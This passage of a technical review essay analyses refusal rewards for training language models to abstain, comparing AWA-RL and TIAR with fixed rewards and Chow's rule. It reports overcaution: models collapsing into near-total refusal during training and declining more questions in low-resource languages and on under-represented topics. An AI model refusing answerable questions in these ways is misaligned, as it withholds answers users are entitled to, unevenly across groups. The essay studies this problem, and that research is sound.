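*No Answer Needed* (2025) gives another reason to expect partial transfer. The paper describes probes trained to predict from the question alone whether a model's answer would be right. Across several datasets, a probe trained on TriviaQA gave its lowest scores to questions that models answered with "I don't know", below those they tried to answer and got wrong. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from example replies often fails to carry over to new domains.

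Zhang and colleagues ran a limited test of transfer by training the AWA-RL model on questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA and also evaluating it on HotpotQA. The change of domain is small because the questions in all three datasets require several facts from Wikipedia.

The model could memorise some answers during AWA-RL's five passes through its training questions. Its current success rate on those questions would then be higher than on equally difficult new ones, and the training might reward answering more than it should. Measuring *p* before these passes prevents them from inflating it, but doesn't help if the model had already seen the benchmark questions during its original training. Terven and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out for their own test questions.

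### Topics and languages the model knows less well

Zhang and colleagues' method gives a model a larger reward for refusing a question when its success rate is low. They warn that this could make the model decline more questions about minority cultures and under-represented groups, or in languages with little training data. We can't tell whether this happens from their experiments, which used three English question sets.

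Success rates differ by topic. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on facts about Nigeria, the UK and the US. When asked in English, the models were about 30 percentage points less accurate on Nigeria. If a model gets 75% of British questions and 45% of Nigerian ones right, the base refusal rewards are 0.25 and 0.55 when γ is 1. If a search then leaves the model 50% sure of its answer to one question of each kind, it does best to answer the British question and decline the Nigerian one. When γ is 0.2, the rewards fall to 0.06 and 0.15, and the model should answer both.

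Grading errors could add to the difference. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which collects riddles from many communities, individual judge models rejected 25–29% of answers that were valid but different from the reference, compared with only about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply as correct. On topics where valid answers often differ from the reference, estimated success rates would therefore be too low and refusal rewards too high.

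The effect of language on accuracy varies between models. On questions about particular regions, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that 18 of 20 open-weight models were more accurate in English than in the original language, by up to 11 points. All four frontier models were more accurate in the original language, by 4 to 10 points. If a method is trained only on English questions, no question in another language would have a refusal reward, so language differences would come from how well abstention transfers from English.

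Several tests have found unequal abstention in models with no known use of query-specific rewards:

- In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), models were told that some mathematics problems might have no solution. The multilingual ones wrongly declined solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. A model adapted to French abstained most in French, and one adapted to Greek abstained most in Greek, so extra training in a language doesn't necessarily prevent this.
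- In *Location Not Found* (2026), the share of replies without a concrete answer ranged from 11% in English to 28% in Hebrew. Some of these were vague or off-topic and not refusals.
- *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) asked Llama-3 about AI in 213 countries. Its claims that no reliable sources existed were most common for regions with a history of exclusion from the digital economy.
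- In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 0.4% of medical questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. With 400 replies per language, those figures represent only six and eight refusals, and GPT-5.4 declined just 0.06% overall.

A developer could check for the same pattern before training by comparing average refusal rewards across topics. After training, the developer could make the model answer the questions it declined and compare the accuracy of those answers across topics and languages. This is a better test than comparing abstention rates alone, because a model that knows less about a topic has good reason to abstain more often.

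## Should the threshold depend on how hard the question is?

AWA-RL sets higher thresholds for harder questions. This would need justification even if every estimated success rate were exact, because Chow's rule, the standard result on when to abstain, does not adjust the threshold for difficulty.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and used them to work out the best possible system. In 1970 he published the rule that now carries his name. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. If *q* is the probability that the model's answer is right, given everything it has seen, the model should answer when:

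*q* > 1 − *c*

(A refusal reward of *r* on the scale of 1 and 0 is the same as a cost of 1 − *r*, so this is the threshold from the first section in another notation.)

The threshold depends only on the costs. Difficulty affects the decision through *q*, which is low more often on hard questions. The exact value of *q* matters only near the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), abstaining costs 0.2, so any probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

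The cost of abstaining can differ between questions, and when it does, different thresholds are justified. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost *c*(*x*) for each input *x*, so the threshold becomes 1 − *c*(*x*). In *RISAN* (2021), a network learns a rejection rule that varies by input, but the developer still supplies the cost of rejection.

With a courage factor of 1, AWA-RL's base reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the prior success rate. In Chow's terms, this makes the cost of abstaining equal to *p*, so the cost depends on which model is answering. Suppose two models are each 80% sure of the right dose of a medicine, but their prior success rates on the question are 0.9 and 0.1. The first model's threshold is 0.1, so it should answer, and the second model's is 0.9, so it should abstain. But the patient would face the same 20% risk of a wrong dose from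 either model.

### Counting difficulty twice

The main objection to a threshold of 1 − *p* is that it counts difficulty twice. A low success rate already lowers the model's confidence, and the rule also raises the confidence required to answer.

Odds show exactly what is counted twice. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1/9, and a probability of 0.9 to odds of 9. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the model is to see this evidence when its answer is right than when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds of being right after seeing the evidence are:

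*q* / (1 − *q*) = *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains and abstaining scores 0, Chow's threshold is 0.5, or odds of 1. The two rules then require different strengths of evidence:

- threshold of 0.5: answer when *L* > (1 − *p*) / *p*
- threshold of 1 − *p*: answer when *L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*)²

Chow's rule already requires stronger evidence on a hard question. With *p* at 0.1, the evidence has to favour the answer by more than 9 to 1. The other rule squares this ratio, requiring more than 81 to 1.

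Suppose two questions have the same stakes: +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The easy question has a prior success rate of 0.9. Nine times in ten, the model finds evidence that makes it 96% sure, and otherwise it is 36% sure. The hard question has a prior success rate of 0.1. One time in ten, the model finds evidence that makes it 70% sure, and otherwise it is about 3% sure. All of these confidence levels are calibrated.

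| Question and evidence | How often | Confidence | Average score for answering | Fixed cutoff of 0.5 | Threshold of 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, strong evidence | 90% | 0.96 | +0.92 | Answer | Answer |
| Easy, weak evidence | 10% | 0.36 | −0.28 | Abstain | Answer |
| Hard, strong evidence | 10% | 0.70 | +0.40 | Answer | Abstain |
| Hard, weak evidence | 90% | 0.03 | −0.93 | Abstain | Abstain |

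The fixed cutoff earns 0.9 × 0.92 on the easy question and 0.1 × 0.40 on the hard one, for a total of 0.868. Using a threshold of 0.1 for the easy question and 0.9 for the hard one earns 0.800. Compared with the fixed cutoff, this loses 0.028 on the easy question, because the model answers even when its evidence points against its answer, and 0.040 on the hard question, because it abstains even after finding good evidence.

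The second loss is a particular problem for a search agent, whose purpose is to find evidence for answers it didn't already know. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent still abstains after a search raises its confidence from 0.1 to 0.7.

### What changes when there is no new evidence

The double counting is harmless if the model learns nothing during an attempt. Its confidence then equals *p*, and a refusal reward of 1 − *p* has the same cutoff as a fixed reward of 0.5. The two rewards differ only in the margin, which is how much more answering earns than abstaining:

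- fixed reward of 0.5: *p* − 0.5
- reward of 1 − *p*: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2 × (*p* − 0.5)

The query-specific reward therefore doubles the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining at every success rate. At a success rate of 0.9, the expected reward is 0.8 higher for answering than for abstaining, instead of 0.4 higher. At 0.1, it is 0.8 lower instead of 0.4 lower.

TIAR gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 1 − 2*p* for abstaining. Answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so its margin over abstaining is 4*p* − 2, compared with 2*p* − 1 when abstaining earns 0. The cutoff again stays at 0.5.

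A larger margin can still change how fast the model learns. In the earlier group of 4 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, one third of the attempted answers are correct. With a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining, GRPO gives abstentions an advantage 0.40 higher than the average for answers. With a reward of 1 − 1/3, the gap is 0.77, nearly twice as large. But the larger reward also lowers the advantage of a correct answer from 1.51 to 1.35, so the coupling problem remains.

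With a fixed refusal reward, the margin between answering and abstaining already changes with the success rate. In the case without new evidence, the proposed replacement multiplies all these margins by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues are therefore not quite right that fixed rewards ignore differences in difficulty, and neither are Pan and colleagues when they say that a reward of 0 treats all questions as equally difficult.

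### Is TIAR's reward optimal?

Pan and colleagues call 1 − 2*p* the optimal abstention reward. They derive it by taking the expected loss the model avoids by abstaining, 1 − *p*, and subtracting the expected gain it gives up, *p*.

This difference is how much better abstaining is than answering when an abstention earns 0, so it already subtracts the value of answering. If we use it as the reward for abstaining, we subtract that value a second time when we compare the reward with the value of answering.

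They also don't name a goal that this reward achieves better than others. If the goal is the highest score on the scale of +1, 0 and −1, a refusal reward of 0 is already optimal, because the model trains on the same score it is meant to maximize. Without new evidence, the reward of 1 − 2*p* leads to the same decisions, as would any other reward that is above 2*p* − 1 on questions with a success rate below 0.5 and below it on the rest. With new evidence, the reward of 1 − 2*p* leads to the losses in the two-question example.

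The method they actually use is milder than this reward. TIAR adds λ × (1 − 2*p̂*) to the advantage of abstaining, where *p̂* is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered. If σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the resulting threshold is:

0.5 + λ × σ × (1 − 2*p̂*) / 2

Since σ is at most 1, the default λ of 1 puts the threshold between 0.5 and 1 − *p̂*. If the model nearly always answers the two questions above, σ is about 0.6 in a large group, and the thresholds are about 0.26 and 0.74. Both errors still occur, because 0.36 is above the first threshold and 0.70 is below the second.

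The error on the hard question may correct itself, because *p̂* changes as the model becomes more selective. The incentive to abstain is much stronger when the model is 3% sure than when it is 70% sure, so it should stop giving its worst answers first. If it answers only with strong evidence, *p̂* rises to 0.7 and the threshold falls to about 0.44, so the model keeps those answers. On the easy question, *p̂* is high whether or not the model is selective, and the model should still answer when it is 36% sure. A success rate measured before training, as in AWA-RL, does not change this way.

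### Thresholds that follow the stakes

A question's difficulty is often a poor guide to how much harm a wrong answer could do. The result of an obscure football match is hard to know, but a wrong answer does little harm. The usual dose of a common drug may be easy for a model, but an error could be dangerous. If the model gets the dose right 95% of the time, a refusal reward of 1 − *p* sets the threshold at 0.05.

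Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating the threshold in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and they give the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) for an error. The penalty is 1 when *t* is 0.5, 3 when it is 0.75 and 9 when it is 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some national exams have used similar penalties and told students in advance.

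Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that grading can be objective even with an arbitrary target, as long as the model is told the target. One model could then be the best at every target. If the penalty is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls tests that state the penalty "open rubric" evaluations.

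Models don't necessarily follow a stated threshold. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%.

Training a model to follow the target also failed at first. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO. They drew a random target for each training question, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match it. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the target, and the model refused too often even when the target was 0. They blamed the noise from training on so many targets at once.

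*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As with refusal rewards, this division cancels the effect of the penalty's size in any group with only two different rewards. Groups with all three outcomes were rare in the paper's training runs and became rarer over time, so training did little to make the model treat a target of 0.9 differently from one of 0.1.

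Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide. The large penalties at high targets could then dominate training, so they multiply all the rewards for a target *t* by (1 − *t*)^*b*:

- correct: (1 − *t*)^*b*
- wrong: −*t* × (1 − *t*)^(*b* − 1)
- abstaining: 0

With a target of 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 when *b* is 0. When *b* is 1, a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The threshold is 0.9 in both cases. During training, *b* rises from 0 to 1 so that the model gets a strong signal early on and smaller, more stable updates later.

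As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter model trained in this way rose from about 19% to 49% across eight sets of questions. Its precision rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at every target, which is good evidence that the division caused the earlier failure.

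A developer can also train without choosing a target. In their second method, Wu and colleagues have the model state a confidence *s* with each answer and calculate what it would earn if every user's cutoff were applied to that confidence. For a cutoff of *t*, a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. (Pan and colleagues describe this refusal reward as part of a method in which the user states *t* in advance, but that version used the penalty above.) Averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, the reward becomes:

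- correct: 2*s* − *s*²
- wrong: −*s*²

If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the average reward is 2*qs* − *s*², which is highest when *s* equals *q*. The model therefore does best by stating its true confidence, and each user can apply a cutoff afterwards. A developer who expects mostly cautious users could give high cutoffs more weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a wide range of such weightings preserve the incentive to state confidence honestly. The weights reflect the users' stakes and don't depend on the model's success rate on a question.

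### Difficulty as a training aid

A defender of AWA-RL could reply that its reward was never meant to measure how bad an abstention is. A reward that gets this wrong could still produce a better model if it helps prevent a collapse into refusal during training.

The courage factor also reduces the double counting. At 0.2, the paper's best-performing setting, the base rewards set thresholds of about 0.02 and 0.37 for the two example questions. The model should then answer the hard question when it finds strong evidence, and it earns 0.840 in total. A fixed refusal reward of 0.245, which gives the same cutoff when there is no new evidence, leads to the same decisions and score.

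This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the aid should change the threshold. In RLEC, He and colleagues instead multiply the rewards for all three outcomes by the same factor, which changes how strongly the model learns but not the best decision. A developer could do the same for hard questions, as long as the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. AWA-RL changes only the reward for abstaining, so its aid also moves the threshold.

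A developer could also phase out the aid, the way RLEC changes *b* during training. AWA-RL keeps its base rewards until the end of training, when the model should already know how to search, so the final model also learns any distortion in the threshold.

### Correcting confidence on hard questions

Chow's rule assumes that *q* is accurate. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is inappropriate when confidence scores are inexact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reached a similar conclusion about errors in estimated probabilities and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data.

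A threshold of 1 − *p* is exactly right if the model judges the evidence correctly but ignores how hard the question is, as if every answer had started with an even chance of being right. Its stated confidence *s* then corresponds to odds of *L*, without the factor *p* / (1 − *p*) for the prior success rate. With equal stakes, the model should answer when *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than 1 − *p*. Difficulty is counted only once because it affects the threshold but not the stated confidence.

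For example, if such a model is 70% sure of its answers to an easy question (*p* = 0.9) and a hard one (*p* = 0.1), the true probabilities that those answers are correct are about 95% and 21%. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would accept both answers, while thresholds of 0.1 for the easy question and 0.9 for the hard one would correctly accept only the first.

RLEC's results suggest that models can be too confident on hard questions. He and colleagues measured how far precision fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. A model with accurate confidence that followed its instructions would have no shortfall on any set of questions, however hard. These are some of the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

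| Question set | Correct with a target of 0 | Average shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36% | 16 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 20% | 9 |
| AA-Omniscience | 14% | 26 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short facts) | 5% | 38 |

Stricter cutoffs on the harder sets would have reduced these shortfalls, but the success rate alone is a poor guide to how much stricter they should be. The model did only slightly better on AIME than on AA-Omniscience, yet its shortfall on AIME was about a third as large, perhaps because its training included mathematics. The right correction depends on how wrong the model's confidence is, which a developer has to measure.

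It's also unclear why this correction should go into the training reward. If the model can't distinguish the hard question from the easy one, it can't apply a different threshold to each and can only respond to the average refusal reward, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0.1 and 0.9 and the two questions are equally common. If it can distinguish them, a fixed reward of 0.5 already trains it to abstain on the hard one, where its answers are right only 21% of the time. A query-specific reward might speed up this learning, but once the model has learned the base rate, the reward adjusts for difficulty a second time.

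A developer could test whether a model needs the correction by checking whether a question's difficulty helps to predict if the model's answer is correct, after accounting for the model's confidence. If it does, the confidence doesn't fully reflect the base rate. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) used a similar analysis to study abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer, then used the model's confidence and the question's difficulty to model the chance that it would abstain.

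### Annoyance at unnecessary refusals

The reply that fits best with Chow's rule is that users may object more when a model declines an easy question. Someone who asks for the capital of France and gets "I don't know" may stop trusting the model altogether. If so, abstaining does more harm on easy questions, and the threshold should be lower for them.

Users' preferences would have to determine the size of that loss, and a threshold of 1 − *p* implies some unlikely ones. If a correct answer is worth +1 and a wrong one −1, this threshold implies that an abstention is worth −0.8 when the success rate is 0.9 and +0.8 when it is 0.1. Users would have to find an abstention almost as bad as a wrong answer on the easy question, and almost as good as a correct answer on the hard one. But someone with a hard question may value a correct answer more than usual, because it is hard to find elsewhere.

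Users also judge difficulty by their own standards. Kalai and colleagues discuss a task that is trivial for most people, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", at which DeepSeek-V3 did worse than DeepSeek-R1. A model with a low success rate on this task would get a high reward for declining it, even though users would probably find the refusal especially annoying. To account for such reactions, a developer could set the score for abstaining directly. For example, a score of −0.2 on every question that most people can answer would give those questions a threshold of 0.4, whatever the model's success rate.

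## Do query-specific refusal rewards beat fixed ones in experiments?

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training search agents with AWA-RL and with several fixed refusal rewards. AWA-RL usually did better, but they didn't test whether the query-specific part of the reward caused the improvement.

All the agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained on 5,000 questions. They searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, taking up to 20 turns per question. Some started with reinforcement learning, while others first imitated successful searches by a stronger model, GPT-oss-120b. The test questions came from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA.

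Zhang and colleagues report a test size of 1,000 questions, which could mean the total or the number per set. One agent abstained on 0.1% of the MuSiQue questions, so each set probably had about 1,000.

### Results after fine-tuning

These are the average results for the agents that first learned to search by imitation:

| Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | RA-F1 | Correct − wrong |
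|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 0.556 | 11.6 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 0.553 | 21.5 |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 0.561 | 27.6 |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% | 0.550 | 29.7 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 74.7% | 0.540 | 29.3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% | 62.8% | 0.582 | 21.5 |
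| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 0.585 | 25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% | 66.4% | 0.573 | 24.3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% | 69.9% | 0.568 | 27.4 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 0.561 | 29.9 |

(Precision and RA-F1 are averages of the three sets' scores, so they differ slightly from what the other columns would give.)

AWA-RL with a courage factor γ of 0.2 raised precision by 10.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, compared with a refusal reward of 0. Every AWA-RL setting scored at least as high on RA-F1 as the best fixed reward.

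RA-F1 favours frequent answering, though. At a score of 0.585, any extra answer with more than about a 29% chance of being right raises it. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the best settings of the two methods score almost the same, 29.9 for AWA-RL and 29.7 for a fixed reward. If a wrong answer loses twice as many points as a correct one gains, a fixed reward of 0.8 scores 16.0 and AWA-RL at most 14.0. AWA-RL is therefore better only for users who want an agent that abstains fairly rarely.

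Imitation alone, without reinforcement learning, also came fairly close to AWA-RL in that range. When 10% of the example searches ended in a refusal, the agent got 52.5% of the questions right and abstained on 10.9%. AWA-RL with γ at 0.125 got 54.5% right and abstained on 12.5%.

### Comparing agents that abstain equally often

An agent that abstains less has more chances to be right, so a fair comparison of accuracy needs similar abstention rates. The two closest rates are 23.9%, for the agent trained with a fixed reward of 0.2, and 22.5%, for the AWA-RL agent with γ = 0.25. Per 1,000 questions, the AWA-RL agent gave 21 more correct answers and 7 fewer wrong ones than the fixed-reward agent.

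For the other settings, a straight line between the two nearest fixed-reward agents estimates the accuracy of fixed rewards at the same abstention rate. A developer could reach any point on that line by choosing at random between the two agents for each question, so the estimate is a reasonable minimum for what fixed rewards can achieve.

| AWA-RL setting | Abstained | AWA-RL accuracy | Fixed-reward accuracy at the same rate | Gap, percentage points |
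|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.125 | 12.5% | 54.5% | 52.0% | 2.5 |
| γ = 0.2 | 19.2% | 52.9% | 50.1% | 2.8 |
| γ = 0.25 | 22.5% | 50.9% | 49.2% | 1.7 |
| γ = 0.5 | 30.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 0.9 |
| γ = 1 | 38.3% | 45.8% | 45.2% | 0.6 |

AWA-RL is ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks as abstention rises. The evidence on fixed rewards is weakest where the three largest gaps occur. Zhang and colleagues tried no fixed reward between 0 and 0.2 on the fine-tuned model, so there are no fixed-reward results between 1.2% and 23.9% abstention. A reward of 0.1 might have done better than the straight line, and if the agent trained at 0.2 did badly by chance, all three gaps are overstated.

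They report no repeated runs, but two of the agents appear in two comparisons each, with different accuracies. The fine-tuned agent with no refusal reward scores 54.4% in one and 55.2% in the other, and the agent without fine-tuning scores 47.2% and 49.3%. If these are separate runs of the same setup, as they seem to be, chance alone can move accuracy by one or two points. The limited number of test questions adds an uncertainty of about one point to each comparison. The gaps of 0.6 and 0.9 points could therefore easily be noise, and even the gap of 2.8 points would need a repeat run to confirm it.

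### Results on each question set

Most of the gain over a fixed reward comes from MuSiQue, the hardest set:

| Question set | Correct, fixed 0.2 | Correct, γ = 0.25 | Abstained, fixed 0.2 | Abstained, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 33.9% | 37.8% | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.7% | 48.0% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 66.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% |

After adjusting for the small differences in abstention, the gap is about 3.5 points on MuSiQue, 0.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.1 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA result is mildly encouraging because AWA-RL's training included no questions from that dataset.

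The effect of abstaining on accuracy also varied by dataset. With γ at 0.2, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell to 50.8%, from 59.1% without a refusal reward. It rose by 0.3 points on MuSiQue and 1.0 points on HotpotQA, even though the agent abstained more often on both.

Where the agents abstain seems to depend more on their starting model than on the query-specific reward. The agent trained with γ at 0.2 declined 13.7% of MuSiQue questions and 34.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, although a reward that favours abstention on hard questions should lead to the most abstention on MuSiQue. Agents trained with fixed rewards, or to imitate searches that included refusals, also abstained less on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without fine-tuning, AWA-RL led to more abstention on MuSiQue (38.7%) than on 2WikiMultiHopQA (16.3%).

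### Results without fine-tuning

AWA-RL's advantage over fixed rewards looks much larger for agents that had not first learned to search. Fixed rewards of 0.05 and 0.1 both led to 99.9% abstention. A reward of 0.2 led to 92.1%, and the agent got almost none of its remaining answers right. AWA-RL avoided this collapse at every setting:

| Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
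| Fixed, 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 48.7% | 40.9% | 10.4% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 38.1% | 22.4% | 39.5% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 32.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% |

The value of γ still matters a lot. With γ at 1, the agent abstained on 36% of the questions, but only half of the answers it gave were right, the same share as without a refusal reward.

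Zhang and colleagues also avoided a collapse without a general refusal reward, by training an agent on a mixture in which 20% of the questions were unanswerable. It got 42.5% of the test questions right and 28.2% wrong, close to AWA-RL's 44.1% and 29.0% with γ at 0.25. But this method was harder to control, because abstention rose from 6% to 52% when the share of unanswerable questions in the mixture rose from 10% to 30%.

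### Which part of AWA-RL helped?

Zhang and colleagues never combined AWA-RL's batch penalty with a constant base reward, so their results can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the query-specific base rewards.

The results listed for γ = 0 almost certainly come from the same runs as those for a fixed reward of 0, since the figures are identical on all three question sets, with and without fine-tuning. A separate γ = 0 run would have supplied the missing experiment, because every base reward would be 0 while the batch penalty would still push abstention towards its 5% floor.

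The batch penalty probably prevented the collapse. With γ at 0.2, the base reward is above 0.05 for every question with a prior success rate below 0.77. A fixed reward of only 0.05 caused a collapse, so these base rewards probably would have caused one too if the batch penalty could not push them below zero.

The fine-tuned agents' abstention rates also fit this explanation. If the prior success rates are still accurate, γ = 1 gives the same cutoff as a fixed reward of 0.5. AWA-RL abstained on 38.3% of the questions at γ = 1, close to the roughly 38% found by linear interpolation between the abstention rates for fixed rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. At γ = 0.125, the equivalent fixed reward is 0.19, but AWA-RL abstained on only 12.5% of the questions, about half as often as the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2. A batch penalty that reduces abstention when the threshold is low could produce this difference.

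The missing experiment would give every question the same base reward, keep the batch penalty, and adjust that reward until the agent abstained as often as one trained with AWA-RL. Another test would shuffle the prior success rates among the training questions. This would keep the same range of rewards but remove their connection to difficulty, so any remaining advantage could not come from matching rewards to questions.

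Even a clean result would apply only to one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of task, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Fixed rewards in other experiments

Fixed rewards have worked better elsewhere than they did for the agents that collapsed. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They then tested the models on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are the averages when the models had retrieved documents to read:

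| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama, +1 for correct, −1 otherwise | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, +1 for correct, −1 otherwise | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The TruthRL models also abstained more on harder questions, even though their refusal reward was always 0. The Llama model declined 24% of all CRAG questions but 84.5% of the ones that almost no method could answer. It declined 69% of the MuSiQue questions and 2.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

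Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Abstention on CRAG rose with the reward, from 15.4% at −0.5 to 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5. These rewards correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

In a later replication, the refusal reward gave much less control over how often models answered. Junwei Zhang and colleagues (not the AWA-RL team) trained TruthRL at the same three rewards on three models and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the share rose from 38% at a reward of −0.5 to 46% at 0.5, although a higher refusal reward should have lowered it.

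Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also covered lower rewards for abstaining. The model answered nearly every question when abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. When the reward rose to −0.9, the share of questions it answered fell sharply, and further increases changed little.

A reward of −0.9 on this scale equals 0.05 on AWA-RL's. At that value, the search agent built on the same model abstained on 99.9% of the questions. The TruthRL models never abstained that often. At −0.5, Qwen still answered between 19% and 74% of the questions, depending on the question set. The TruthRL models didn't have to search, and their training kept a small KL penalty, so the search agent's result doesn't show that a fixed reward of 0.05 is always unworkable.

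### How far the starting model decides the outcome

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that the same fixed rewards could have very different effects on two models. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −1, and the reward for abstaining varied:

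| Refusal reward | Threshold | Granite correct | Granite abstained | Qwen correct | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

The difference fits Che and colleagues' condition for collapse, that answering everything scores worse than abstaining on everything. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, which is below the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65 at which it mostly stopped answering. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the highest threshold, and never collapsed. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but chance can't explain Granite's move from 0% to 100%.

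Training before reinforcement learning mattered as much as the choice of model. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned some Granite models on the medical questions, with "I don't know" as the target answer for a random 30% of the questions. With a refusal reward of 0, these models abstained on 73% of the test questions. When "I don't know" was instead the target for the questions the original model got wrong, the models abstained on only 7%. The same approach on competition mathematics led to 96% abstention.

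Without fine-tuning, Granite had the opposite problem on mathematics. It initially abstained on 0.03% of the problems, which gave the training algorithm almost no refusals to reinforce. After training with a refusal reward of −0.25, it never abstained. A single fixed value can't suit all these starting points, which supports adjusting the reward to the model and the stage of training but doesn't show that the reward should also vary between questions.

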